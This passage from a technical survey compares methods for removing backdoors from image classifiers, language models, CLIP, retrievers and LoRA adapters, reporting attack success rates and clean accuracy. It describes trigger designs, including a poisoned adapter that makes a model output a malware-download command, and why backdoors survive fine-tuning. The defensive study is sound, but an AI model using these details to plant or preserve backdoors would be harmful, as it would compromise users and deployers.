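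Many published results may therefore overstate the accuracy a defender would get with images that were not used in training. Wei and colleagues list FT-SAM, SAU, NAD, D3 and BackdoorBench among the work that used training images. They also list Wu and Wang, who in fact held their defender's images out of training.

The next table shows clean accuracy after repair, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 networks with the BadNets backdoor. The attack success rate never exceeded 3.23%, so the source of the images mattered only for accuracy.

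| Method | Held-out | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External | Held-out minus external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Polarizer | 87.85 | 87.58 | 87.30 | 84.33 | 3.5 |
| ANP | 89.03 | 86.91 | 88.44 | 82.74 | 6.3 |
| SAU | 86.79 | 87.58 | 88.50 | 79.87 | 6.9 |
| FST | 86.53 | 86.31 | 85.04 | 77.55 | 9.0 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 | 89.72 | 87.82 | 79.66 | 10.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.72 | 88.23 | 86.19 | 76.42 | 12.3 |

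Wei and colleagues conclude that ANP and Neural Polarizer are slightly less sensitive to the source because they change the network less. The results with external images support this, since those two methods lost an average of 4.9 points after the switch, compared with 9.7 for the four fine-tuning methods. But SAU lost barely more than ANP, and ANP lost the most accuracy of any method on the brightness-shifted images.

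Mismatched data also affect defences that clean the input instead of repairing the network. *BDFirewall* (2025) uses purification models that normally train on CIFAR-10. Training them on CIFAR-100 instead lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 5.31 points over 11 attacks and raised the attack success rate by 1.14 points.

### Neural Polarizer's single layer

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Polarizer*, keep all the weights of the backdoored network fixed and insert one new layer near its end. The name comes from the optical filter that lets through light waves of some orientations and blocks others. At each position in the image, the layer takes the outputs h of the C channels and replaces them with

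h′ = Ah + b

where A is a C × C matrix and b is a list of C numbers. Suppose that a trigger always shifts h along the same direction u, which has length 1. Setting A = I − uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, would then remove everything along u and leave the rest of h unchanged. Ordinary images would suffer only to the extent that they also use that direction. With 512 channels, A has 262,144 weights, about 2% as many as ResNet-18.

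The defender doesn't know u, so Zhu and colleagues train the layer on simulated triggers:

1. Start with A = I and b = 0, so that the layer changes nothing, and train it briefly on the clean images.
2. For each clean image, take the wrong class with the highest score as a guess at the target class.
3. Find a small disturbance that pushes the image towards that class.
4. Adjust A and b so that the network gives the correct label to both the clean image and the disturbed one.
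5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 passes through the clean set.

The method needs the simulated triggers to remove some backdoors. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer only on clean images, the attack success rate fell to 1.18% for BadNets but stayed at 99.63% for Blend. The full method reduced Blend's rate to 0.41% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 points. So, as with ANP's masks, tuning few weights was not enough by itself.

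The method still worked fairly well with little clean data. With 500 clean images, it left an average accuracy of 89.4% and an average attack success rate of 0.9% across BadNets, SSBA and a low-frequency trigger. With 50 images, these averages were 88.2% and 6.7%. ANP had a higher average accuracy with 500 images, 92.1%, but its average attack success rate was 27.0%.

### Adjusting the images to suit the network

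Wei and colleagues also propose a way to make mismatched images more useful. Guided Input Calibration changes the images before repair begins:

1. Take an image x with its correct label y, and add a blank pattern ε.
2. Adjust ε in 100 steps to lower the backdoored network's loss on y. Keep the weights fixed, and don't let any pixel value change by more than 0.1.
3. Do the same for every other image, each with its own pattern.
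4. Run any repair method on the adjusted images x + ε.

This is the reverse of I-BAU's trigger search, which looks for a pattern that raises the loss. The reasoning is that a network is most confident about images like those it trained on, so raising its confidence should make an unfamiliar image more like a training image.

On the external CIFAR-10 images, calibration raised accuracy after repair by 8.6 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 7.3 for FT-SAM, 6.8 for FST, 4.1 for SAU, 3.7 for ANP and 1.7 for Neural Polarizer. This recovered between half and three quarters of the accuracy each method had lost by using external images instead of held-out ones. Across the table's four sources, the attack success rate rose in 15 of 24 cases, but never by more than a point. Wei and colleagues attribute the rises to the better match, because unfamiliar images help dislodge the backdoor.

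Calibration recovered only part of the lost accuracy when the clean data matched the training data very poorly. After FT-SAM repaired Tiny-ImageNet networks with synthetic images, accuracy was 15–22% for three attacks, and calibration raised it to 40–45%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, backdoored networks of the same design scored 55–58% before repair.

Wei and colleagues support the method with a theorem for networks with two classes. If the network has the same confidence p in an adjusted image g(x) and a training image x′, then

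‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) (ln((1 − p)/p))²

Here φ gives an image's features, M is the greatest length those features can have, and W holds the last layer's weights. The bound is loose unless p is close to the highest confidence the network can reach. If that maximum is 99.995% and p is 99%, the bound still allows the two sets of features to be 1.78M apart, and the greatest possible distance between any two sets is 2M.

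Images from the target class also pose a risk, because the pattern that most raises the network's confidence in them might resemble the trigger. Training on those images would then strengthen the backdoor. Wei and colleagues limit the size of ε partly for this reason, and report that the adjusted images don't look like poisoned ones.

### Selecting or generating a clean set

A defender who trained the network on untrusted data still has that data, most of which is clean. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, select the images that look most trustworthy and use them for repair:

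1. Compute the network's loss on every training image, using a version of cross-entropy designed to cope with wrong labels.
2. Keep the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total.
3. Set an upper limit on each neuron's output, as low as possible without changing the network's outputs on the selected images too much. Triggers often cause unusually large outputs, which the limits cut back.
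4. Fine-tune only the last layer on the selected images.

Low loss doesn't reliably identify clean images, because a backdoored network also gives poisoned images the attacker's label with high confidence. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, about half the images labelled as the target class are poisoned. When Xu and colleagues increased the selection from 1,000 images to 6,000, accuracy and backdoor removal improved at first and then got worse. They suspect the larger selections included more poisoned images.

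On CIFAR-10, PAD-FT lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points over three attacks and two poison rates, and left an average attack success rate of 8.07%. The test images appear to include the target class, in which case the ideal rate would be about 10%. On CIFAR-100, with only 25 selected images per class, accuracy fell by 11.9 points. Without step 4, which fine-tunes the last layer, accuracy fell by only 5.4 points and the attack success rate was already below 1%, so that step did more harm than good on CIFAR-100.

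Selecting clean data may scale better than other approaches. Meta-Sift, which picks out a clean subset before training, was the only defence that worked in Abad and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K. It kept attack success rates at or below 1%, with accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. But against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, it suppressed the backdoor only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

Someone who has only the network can try to generate images from it, as Guan and colleagues did for their tests without clean data. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) similarly generates images for I-BAU. It searches for images that the network classifies confidently, and requires the classification to stay stable when the image or the network changes. As with calibration, the search may reproduce the trigger in images of the target class.

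### Repair without any data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, prune a network using only its weights. A small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere in the network, so their method, CLP, looks for channels whose output can change a lot when the input changes a little. The greatest possible ratio between the two changes is the channel's Lipschitz constant. For channel k in layer l, it is at most

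‖w_k‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_{l−1})

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and σ(Wᵢ) is the largest singular value of layer i. All channels in a layer share every factor except the first, so CLP only has to compare that one. It prunes channels that exceed the layer's average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as negligible.

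Without clean data, a defender can't fine-tune a network to recover the accuracy lost to heavier pruning. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, say this loss is typically more than 10%. Their method, OTBR, makes a copy of the network unlearn random noise with random labels, then prunes the neurons whose weights changed most. To recover accuracy, it matches the pruned network's neurons to those of the original and takes a weighted average of the two networks. They report that OTBR worked against all seven attacks they tried, on three datasets.

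Both methods did much worse when Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested them on ImageNet in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. The table shows clean accuracy / attack success rate for ResNet-50, in per cent. Refool's trigger imitates a reflection. Fine-tuning used 1% of the training data, or about 12,800 images.

| Attack | Before repair | CLP (no data) | OTBR (no data) | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
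| BadNets | 76.46 / 99.11 | 74.2 / 0.0 | 60.5 / 99.3 | 52.5 / 0.7 |
| Blend | 75.98 / 99.89 | 66.5 / 87.9 | 71.6 / 99.1 | 68.4 / 99.9 |
| Refool | 75.65 / 97.73 | 67.8 / 87.2 | 54.3 / 98.4 | 66.8 / 92.3 |
| WaNet | 76.19 / 99.98 | 77.3 / 13.7 | 69.4 / 90.8 | 68.1 / 0.0 |

CLP removed BadNets and lowered accuracy by about two points, but on Refool and Blend it lowered accuracy by eight to nine points without removing either backdoor. OTBR removed none of the four backdoors. Fine-tuning failed against the same two attacks as CLP, so clean data did not guarantee success. The accuracy figures warrant some caution because accuracy is sometimes higher after CLP than before, by as much as 5.3 points for one network not in the table. Pruning alone is unlikely to cause such a gain.

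### Does training a new network on clean images remove the backdoor?

A defender can also use distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate the suspect network's (the teacher's) outputs on clean images. Lee and colleagues distilled backdoored ResNet-50 networks into ResNet-18 students on ImageNet. Every student had an attack success rate below 1% for the four attacks in the table.

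Distilling the model into a new student can work where fine-tuning fails. In the linear example, fine-tuning on clean images leaves the trigger's large weight in place, but a student starts without that weight, and training on clean images doesn't create it.

Lee and colleagues then tested what they call a support-persistent backdoor, which relies on a pattern that already occurs in some ordinary images. Some clean images therefore activate the backdoor, and the student can learn it from the teacher's outputs on them. One version used a local image feature and the other a global feature. The students' attack success rates were 96.23% and 96.65%. Their clean accuracy was 68.52% and 70.08%, compared with 70.5% for the student of a teacher without a backdoor, so measuring clean accuracy would do little to reveal the attack.

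Using different images for distillation didn't reliably remove the backdoors. With photographs from the COCO dataset, both backdoors still worked every time. With computer-generated images, the attack success rates were 94.76% and 100%, although the students' clean accuracy was only about 15%. The backdoor disappeared when Lee and colleagues used a 50-class subset of ImageNet and left out the target class. But a defender doesn't know which class to leave out, and a student that never trains on a class can't be expected to recognise it.

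Where the labels come from may matter as much as where the images come from. Distillation takes its labels largely from the suspect network, while fine-tuning uses correct labels, which contradict this kind of backdoor whenever its pattern appears in a clean image. When Lee and colleagues gave the teacher's outputs less weight and the correct labels more, the local version's success rate in a smaller student fell from 94.83% to 52.51%, but the global version's stayed above 93%. Fine-tuning the backdoored networks directly on 1% of the training data reduced the local version's success rate to 35.2% on ResNet-50 and 21.6% on ResNet-18. The global version's success rate fell to 3.0% on ResNet-18, where accuracy also dropped by 13.5 points, but was still 99.8% on ResNet-50.

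## Do the same limits hold for language models and other large models?

Many language models are fine-tuned copies of a public model whose original weights are still available from a source the defender trusts. This often gives someone defending a downloaded language model an advantage over someone defending an image classifier. The tests below used small or medium-sized models, such as Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, so their results may not hold for the largest models.

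### Mixing in trusted weights

An early method, from Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, replaces part of the suspect model with the public one. The attacker in their tests takes BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and publishes the result. The trigger is a rare word such as "cf" or a fixed sentence about a film. The defender has 64 clean examples and proceeds as follows:

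1. Pick a random share ρ of the suspect model's weights to keep.
2. Set all the other weights back to BERT's original values.
3. Fine-tune the mixed model on the 64 examples for 640 steps.
4. Start with ρ at zero and raise it until accuracy on a separate clean validation set passes a chosen threshold.

In symbols, the mixed model is

w_mix = m ⊙ w_suspect + (1 − m) ⊙ w_original

where each entry of m is 0 or 1. The validation set in step 4 is clean data too, so the true data budget is larger than 64.

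Rare trigger words need separate treatment. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker can put much of the backdoor into the trigger word's embedding. If the word never occurs in the clean set, fine-tuning gives that embedding no gradient, just like the trigger's weight in the linear example. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the suspect embeddings with the original ones and score each word by

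‖δ‖ / log(max(f, 20))

where δ is the change in its embedding and f is how often the word occurs in ordinary text. In one model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The method resets the 200 words with the highest scores.

The table shows averages over seven attacks on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels positive or negative.

| Method | Accuracy lost | Attack success left |
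|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.4 points | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.6 points | 100% |
| Fine-mixing | 2.2 points | 16.6% |

With only two classes, any ordinary mistake on a triggered sentence counts as a success for the attacker. The ideal attack success rate for a model with about 90% accuracy is therefore roughly 10%, and Fine-mixing came fairly close. Its final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.1% for the original BERT fine-tuned on the same 64 examples, so the suspect weights it kept were useful.

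With only 8 or 16 clean examples, accuracy fell sharply and the backdoor survived. If the classes are balanced, 64 examples are 32 per class and 8 are only 4 per class, so this limit is similar to those for image classifiers.

Harder tasks needed more data. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. The next table shows results for a trigger sentence that the attacker planted from the start of fine-tuning. The "result" columns give clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent. Before repair, accuracy was about 90% and the attack always succeeded.

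| Clean examples | QQP: weights kept | QQP: result | QQP: original BERT, fine-tuned | QNLI: weights kept | QNLI: result | QNLI: original BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40% | 82.37 / 88.71 | 64.95 | 30% | 84.29 / 86.02 | 49.95 |
| 128 | 30% | 80.58 / 46.31 | 69.78 | 25% | 82.47 / 77.23 | 67.27 |
| 256 | 20% | 81.06 / 41.14 | 73.37 | 20% | 81.90 / 60.74 | 70.07 |
| 512 | 10% | 80.33 / 37.75 | 77.20 | 10% | 80.30 / 21.85 | 75.21 |

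Accuracy stays close to 80% because that was the threshold in step 4. The extra data instead let the defender discard more of the suspect weights, which weakened the backdoor. But fine-tuning the original BERT on 512 examples gives only three to five points less accuracy and never introduces the backdoor. A defender with a trusted public model and a few hundred examples may do better to fine-tune that model and discard the suspect one.

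### What LoRA changes

Full fine-tuning of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so many users fine-tune with LoRA instead. LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, W contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. BA has eight components, each of which responds to one input pattern and adds one output pattern. Unlike tuning singular values, LoRA can create patterns that the layer did not have, but the backdoor remains in W and BA has to counteract it.

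*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) tests how well LoRA does this on BERT, its successor RoBERTa and Meta's LLaMA, all from 2023 or earlier. The attacker poisons each model on one dataset, and the user then fine-tunes it on clean data from another. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent, averaged over the three models and two triggers, a rare word and a fixed sentence. CR consists of product reviews, and RoRA is Luong and Chen's own method.

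| Method | SST-2 | CR |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.8 / 36.1 | 92.0 / 54.5 |
| LoRA | 94.7 / 97.8 | 91.3 / 95.9 |
| RoRA | 94.0 / 9.3 | 91.6 / 5.1 |

LoRA barely weakened the backdoors. Full fine-tuning weakened them more, but not reliably. After full fine-tuning, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 9.35% for RoBERTa with the trigger sentence and 77.63% for BERT with the trigger word. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the rate was still 98% to 100% in all six tests.

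The comparison has two weaknesses. Luong and Chen took the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from an earlier study, while RoRA's figures are the best of several runs. They also did not test small clean sets. SST-2 alone has about 6,900 training sentences, so a shortage of data can't explain why LoRA failed.

### Strength and direction

Many researchers had blamed the low rank of LoRA's updates. Luong and Chen argue that the updates are too weak and point in the wrong directions. They support this with a theorem about a linear classifier. Take a triggered input of length 1, and let σ(W) be the largest singular value of W. Suppose that:

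- W favours the attacker's label over the correct one by at most ρ_bd × σ(W).
- BA favours the correct label on the same input without the trigger by at least ρ_cl × σ(BA).
- Adding the trigger reduces that support by at most ρ_tr × σ(BA).

If the user multiplies the update by s, the correct label wins on the triggered input whenever

s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ(W) / σ(BA))

provided that ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr. Luong and Chen's stated assumption makes ρ_bd a minimum for the backdoor's strength, but their proof needs a maximum, as here.

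Suppose σ(W) is 20 times σ(BA), ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.4 and ρ_tr is 0.2. The update then needs a multiplier above 50, but the usual settings in these experiments give 1 or 2. If ρ_cl rises to 0.7 and ρ_tr falls to 0.1, a multiplier of 17 is enough.

Measurements fit this account. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values of the LoRA updates were much smaller than those of the original weights in every layer shown. When Luong and Chen scaled up LLaMA's update after training, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped abruptly. At a multiplier of 128, clean accuracy fell as well.

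They suggest that LoRA's updates are weak partly because the model has little left to learn. A BERT model poisoned on one set of reviews scored 86% on CR before any fine-tuning on CR. This resembles the problem with image classifiers, where an almost perfect fit to the clean set leaves hardly any gradient. But this can't be the full explanation, because LLaMA started at 51% on SST-2, no better than guessing, and LoRA raised its accuracy to about 96% while the backdoor still worked every time.

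### A stronger update of the same size

RoRA, short for Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation, keeps LoRA's rank and makes three changes:

1. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights' contribution, so that BA has to learn more of the task.
2. It adds the penalty λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²), where U and V hold the output and input patterns of W. This pushes the update away from patterns that W already uses, which may include the trigger's.
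3. After training, it multiplies the update in the top three layers by σ(W)/σ(BA), so that its largest singular value matches that of W.

The penalty in step 2 makes sense only if U and V contain only some of W's patterns, such as the strongest ones. If they contained all the patterns of a full-rank square matrix, the penalty would equal λ(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²), which is ordinary weight decay and penalises all directions equally.

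The scaling in step 3 satisfies the theorem only if ρ_cl − ρ_tr is larger than ρ_bd. A defender without the trigger can't check this.

The next table shows attack success rates on SST-2 with different parts of RoRA.

| Version | RoBERTa, word | RoBERTa, sentence | LLaMA, word | LLaMA, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99.74% | 87.09% | 100% | 100% |
| With step 1 only | 10.34% | 65.68% | 22.99% | 12.76% |
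| With step 2 only | 13.42% | 93.84% | 77.45% | 98.35% |
| With all three | 6.49% | 17.05% | 2.31% | 11.88% |

All four versions train the same number of values, so rank alone did not cause LoRA's failure. Step 1 accounts for most of the backdoor removal, but the result is sensitive to its setting. With LLaMA and the trigger word, switching off 5% of the original weights' contribution instead of 10% left an attack success rate of 54.13%. Luong and Chen chose the setting by trying several, and a defender who can't measure the attack success rate might easily choose a worse one.

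RoRA also failed to remove some backdoors on CoLA. It reduced the trigger word's success rate on BERT to 4.85%, but the trigger sentence still worked 60.06% of the time on BERT and 74.90% on RoBERTa.

### Telling LoRA what to unlearn

LoRA removes backdoors much better when the training includes information about the trigger. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gets this information from inputs that a detector flags while the model is in use.

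Their detector measures how far an input's internal signals lie from those of clean examples, and whether the changes from layer to layer follow one dominant direction. It then sets a threshold that rejects about 5% of clean inputs. For the repair, Hu and colleagues add a rank-32 LoRA to a copy of the suspect model and train it to minimise

λ₁ × (loss on clean examples) − λ₂ × KL(copy ‖ suspect model)

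The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ on the flagged inputs. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the copy's predictions away from the suspect model's on those inputs, while the clean loss preserves ordinary accuracy.

The tests used SST-2 and four attacks, whose triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure and a biblical style of writing. The table gives averages over the four attacks. BART is another language model from before 2020.

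| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3% | 89.6% | 3.3% |
| BART | 92.0% | 91.1% | 2.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3B | 93.9% | 90.7% | 0.5% |

The accuracy loss was sometimes larger. On Qwen2.5-3B with the trigger sentence, accuracy fell from 95.66% to 83.53%.

When Hu and colleagues removed the KL term from BERT's training, accuracy stayed high but the backdoor remained. They had not changed the rank, so removing the backdoor depended on the KL term rather than the size of the update. When they kept the KL term and removed the clean loss, the backdoor disappeared but the model became unusable.

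The repair can work even when the detector misses many triggered inputs. For the grammatical trigger on BERT, the detector appears to have missed about 44% of them, yet the repair cut the attack success rate from 89.69% to 5.48%. But the detector does have to catch some, and a defender who checks a model before anyone has used the trigger has none to flag.

### Reconstructing a trigger for a small adapter

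*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) reconstructs a trigger, so the defender doesn't need triggered inputs. The paper tests image classifiers, not language models, but its method shows how a very small adapter behaves when it has a target. The defender has clean images amounting to 5% of the training set.

The method starts by training a separate rank-8 adapter towards each class. If a backdoor already sends images to a class, the adapter for that class should need only a small change, in a direction the network's weights already support. Arazzi and Nocera therefore compute

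score = z(alignment with the original weights) − z(size of the change)

where z compares a class with all the others. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. They repeat the search with images generated from the network, and treat the result as more reliable if both searches pick the same class.

The defender then reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class, much as Guan and colleagues do. The defender stamps this trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains an adapter to ignore it. If the reconstructed trigger is large and diffuse, the method uses ordinary fine-tuning with clean data instead.

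With 20% of the training data poisoned, the method picked the right class in 86.7% of tests. The next table compares repairs for cases where the method picked the right class, with results averaged over four datasets and several network designs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA as Oracle | 78.2% | 19.9% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% |
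| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% |

The adapter changed 8,000 to 16,000 values, while the other methods worked on networks with 8 million to 87 million values. The adapter kept the most accuracy, but its average attack success rate doesn't show how widely the results varied. The median rate was 9.7%, while the rate for BadNets on CIFAR-100 averaged 46.1%.

The method's main weakness is identifying the target class. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, its list of suspects included the true target only 42% of the time, even though it listed about three of the ten classes on average. When several classes look suspicious, Arazzi and Nocera unlearn each in turn and keep the version in which the attack stops working, a check that a defender can't run without the real trigger.

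### Known and unknown triggers in CLIP

CLIP is a vision-language model that learns to match images with captions. Its training data come from the web, so attackers have many chances to add poisoned pairs.

*Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that earlier repair methods for CLIP failed against simple patterned versions of BadNets and Blend. Its method fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs while pushing its internal representations away from those of the poisoned model. It needs no information about the trigger, and it also worked with synthetic images and captions. Like D3, which pushes an image classifier's last layer away from its old weights, it relies on a large change to the model.

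*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) takes a more targeted approach. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on triggered examples with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor, and records how the weights change. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the suspect weights then weakens the backdoor:

θ_repaired = θ_suspect − α(θ_strengthened − θ_suspect)

In the linear example, the triggered inputs have z = 1, so this fine-tuning increases the trigger's weight v and the subtraction lowers it. With a known trigger, the method removed backdoors almost completely and kept 96% of clean accuracy on average. When the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method has to reconstruct one, and the direction it subtracts is only as good as the reconstruction.

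### When 27,500 clean examples are not enough

Having much more clean data doesn't guarantee removing a backdoor either. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied retrievers, models that find documents for an AI agent answering questions. Their backdoor makes the retriever return irrelevant documents when the question contains the word "author".

The attempt to remove the backdoor used 27,500 clean examples. The table shows F1, a score for how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones, on two sets of questions. A successful repair would bring the scores with the trigger close to those without it.

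| Repair | HotpotQA: clean / triggered | TriviaQA: clean / triggered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 / 25.62 | 72.35 / 46.71 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.51 / 25.46 | 70.62 / 47.50 |
| Pruning 30% of weights, then fine-tuning | 54.16 / 25.52 | 71.74 / 47.64 |

Neither repair had much effect, and training for up to 30 passes through the data didn't help consistently. Adding a strange word to the questions doesn't fully explain the gap, because on 90 questions that already contained "author", the agent's score was up to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retriever than with the original.

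The trigger, "author", is an ordinary word that appeared in 8 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 30 of 1,000 questions from another dataset. The 27,500 clean examples therefore probably included some questions that contained the trigger and were paired with correct documents, but fine-tuning still failed. In the linear example, by contrast, the clean data never contain the trigger.

The source of the clean data may have contributed. The data came from the same collection as the 27,500 clean examples the attacker had also trained on. If the examples were the same, that may have protected the backdoor, as reusing training images sometimes did in Wei, Yang and colleagues' tests.

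Xu and colleagues also planted a second backdoor and trained the retriever to forget it, hoping this would also remove the attacker's. In their diagnostic test, the success rate of their own backdoor rose to 100% and then fell to zero, but the attacker's backdoor survived. They note that the method was designed for image classifiers and may need more adaptation for retrievers.

### When the adapter carries the backdoor

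People also share LoRA adapters without the base model. If the base model is trustworthy, any backdoor must be in the adapter, which leaves the defender far fewer parameters to search. Deleting the adapter removes the backdoor, but it also removes whatever the adapter was trained to do.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested a repair that removes only part of each layer's update. They trained rank-8 adapters on 1,000 clean instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a short code comment at the end of the instruction, and it made the model output a command that downloads and runs malicious software. The repair works as follows:

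1. Run 12 clean instructions through the model, with and without various added suffixes.
2. In each layer, record how each suffix changes the adapter's output.
3. Find the direction u, of length 1, that accounts for most of these changes.
4. Replace B with (I − uuᵀ)B, so that the adapter can no longer produce output along u.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to zero over 1,000 new queries. It took about a second and involved no training.

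The suffixes don't have to resemble the trigger. Polite endings such as ", thank you" also worked. Fu and Gao attribute this to B amplifying one direction more than the others, so that different changes to the input tend to produce changes along the same direction in the output. If so, the method should fail when several directions are about equally strong. They give this as the reason the attack success rate on Spark-X2.6-4B fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

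The repaired adapter may not be worth keeping, because the model predicted ordinary text only slightly better with it than without it. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 23.33 with the repaired adapter and 24.59 when Fu and Gao switched the adapter off.

### Does the projection erase the backdoor?

Fu and Gao tested whether traces of the backdoor remained by merging the repaired adapter into the base model and fine-tuning the result on five poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate on 12 prompts after each pass through those examples.

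| Starting point | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with one direction removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean instructions | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Adapter with six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with directions added from a clean adapter | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |

The repaired adapter relearned the backdoor one pass sooner than the clean base model, so the projection had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Anyone who can fine-tune the model on five poisoned examples gains little from this head start, because they could also plant the backdoor in a clean model with one more pass. The remaining traces matter most if a user later fine-tunes on data that happen to contain a few poisoned examples.

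Removing more directions steadily reduced the head start. With one direction removed from both A and B, 58% of the original response to the suffixes remained, and the backdoor returned fully after one pass. With three removed, 28% remained and the attack worked on nine of the 12 prompts. With six removed, 12% remained and the attack worked on none of them.

The last row's advantage over an adapter trained only on clean instructions disappears in a larger test. Over 50 prompts and three runs, the attack success rates after two passes were 43.3% and 42.0%. Adding directions from a clean adapter also requires having one, and a defender who has one may not need the suspect adapter.

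### When is a small update enough?

A small update has enough capacity to remove a simple trigger. LoRA can make the same kind of projection as Neural Polarizer with a rank of only one. If z is the direction, of length 1, that the trigger adds to a layer's input, setting B = −Wz and A = zᵀ gives

W + BA = W(I − zzᵀ)

so the layer no longer responds to z. For d = 4,096, this update uses only 8,192 values.

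Finding z is the hard part. A small update uses little memory and leaves most of the model unchanged, which is an advantage when the defender has triggered inputs, can reconstruct a trigger that works like the real one, or knows that the backdoor is confined to an adapter.

When the backdoor is in the base weights and the defender has only clean examples, an ordinary LoRA update is usually too weak to remove it. RoRA shows that a stronger update of the same rank can work without a trigger, but so far only with full training sets. Full fine-tuning changes more weights and removes some backdoors that LoRA leaves, but it failed on CoLA and on the retriever with thousands of clean examples.

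## What do the usual measures of success miss?

A repair that lowers average accuracy by two points may reduce accuracy slightly in every class or sharply in one. To see which happens, Song and colleagues measured accuracy for each class. They applied ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3 to networks with BadNets, WaNet or Input-Aware backdoors. The clean set was 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they ran each repair three times with different clean sets.

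For each class c, they calculated

D_c = max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair)

The worst-class loss is the largest D_c. The tail loss is the average D_c over the worst-affected 20% of classes.

Suppose a network has ten equally common classes. After repair, accuracy falls by 12 points on one class and 4 on another, rises by 3 on each of four classes, and stays the same on the other four. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but the worst-class loss is 12 points and the tail loss, averaged over the worst two classes, is 8.

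The next table shows the results for BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. All losses are in percentage points.

| Method | Attack success left | Overall loss | Tail loss | Worst-class loss | Target-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.81% | 0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 | 2.00 |
| Fine-Pruning | 3.74% | 0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 | 3.33 |
| ANP | 5.73% | 1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 | 52.00 |
| I-BAU | 0.77% | 4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 | 8.00 |
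| D3 | 2.06% | 7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 | 2.33 |
| NAD | 0.94% | 8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 | 4.00 |

ANP's overall loss on CIFAR-100 looks small because a 52-point fall in one of its 100 classes lowers the average by only 0.52 points. The damage may fall on the target class because some neurons that carry the backdoor also help the network recognise real members of that class. On CIFAR-10, ANP similarly lowered overall accuracy by 1.20 points but accuracy on the target class by 15.53.

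The target class usually isn't the one that loses the most accuracy. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, it wasn't the worst-affected class in any run. Overall accuracy can even rise while one class gets much worse. When I-BAU repaired traffic-sign networks with the Input-Aware backdoor, overall accuracy rose by 0.69 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected type of sign fell by 25.19 points.

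### How much of the worst-class loss is chance?

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so some classes will appear to get worse by chance. Suppose a repair changes the result on 20 of a class's 100 images, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The change in the class's measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Across 100 such classes, the expected worst-class loss is about 11 points and the expected tail loss is about 6, even if the repair did no real harm to any class.

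By this rough estimate, fine-tuning's losses of 13.67 and 7.05 points could be mostly noise. ANP's 52-point loss is far too large to be mostly noise, and the target class was the worst affected in all three runs. The CIFAR-10 result is also hard to explain by chance, because that dataset has 1,000 test images per class.
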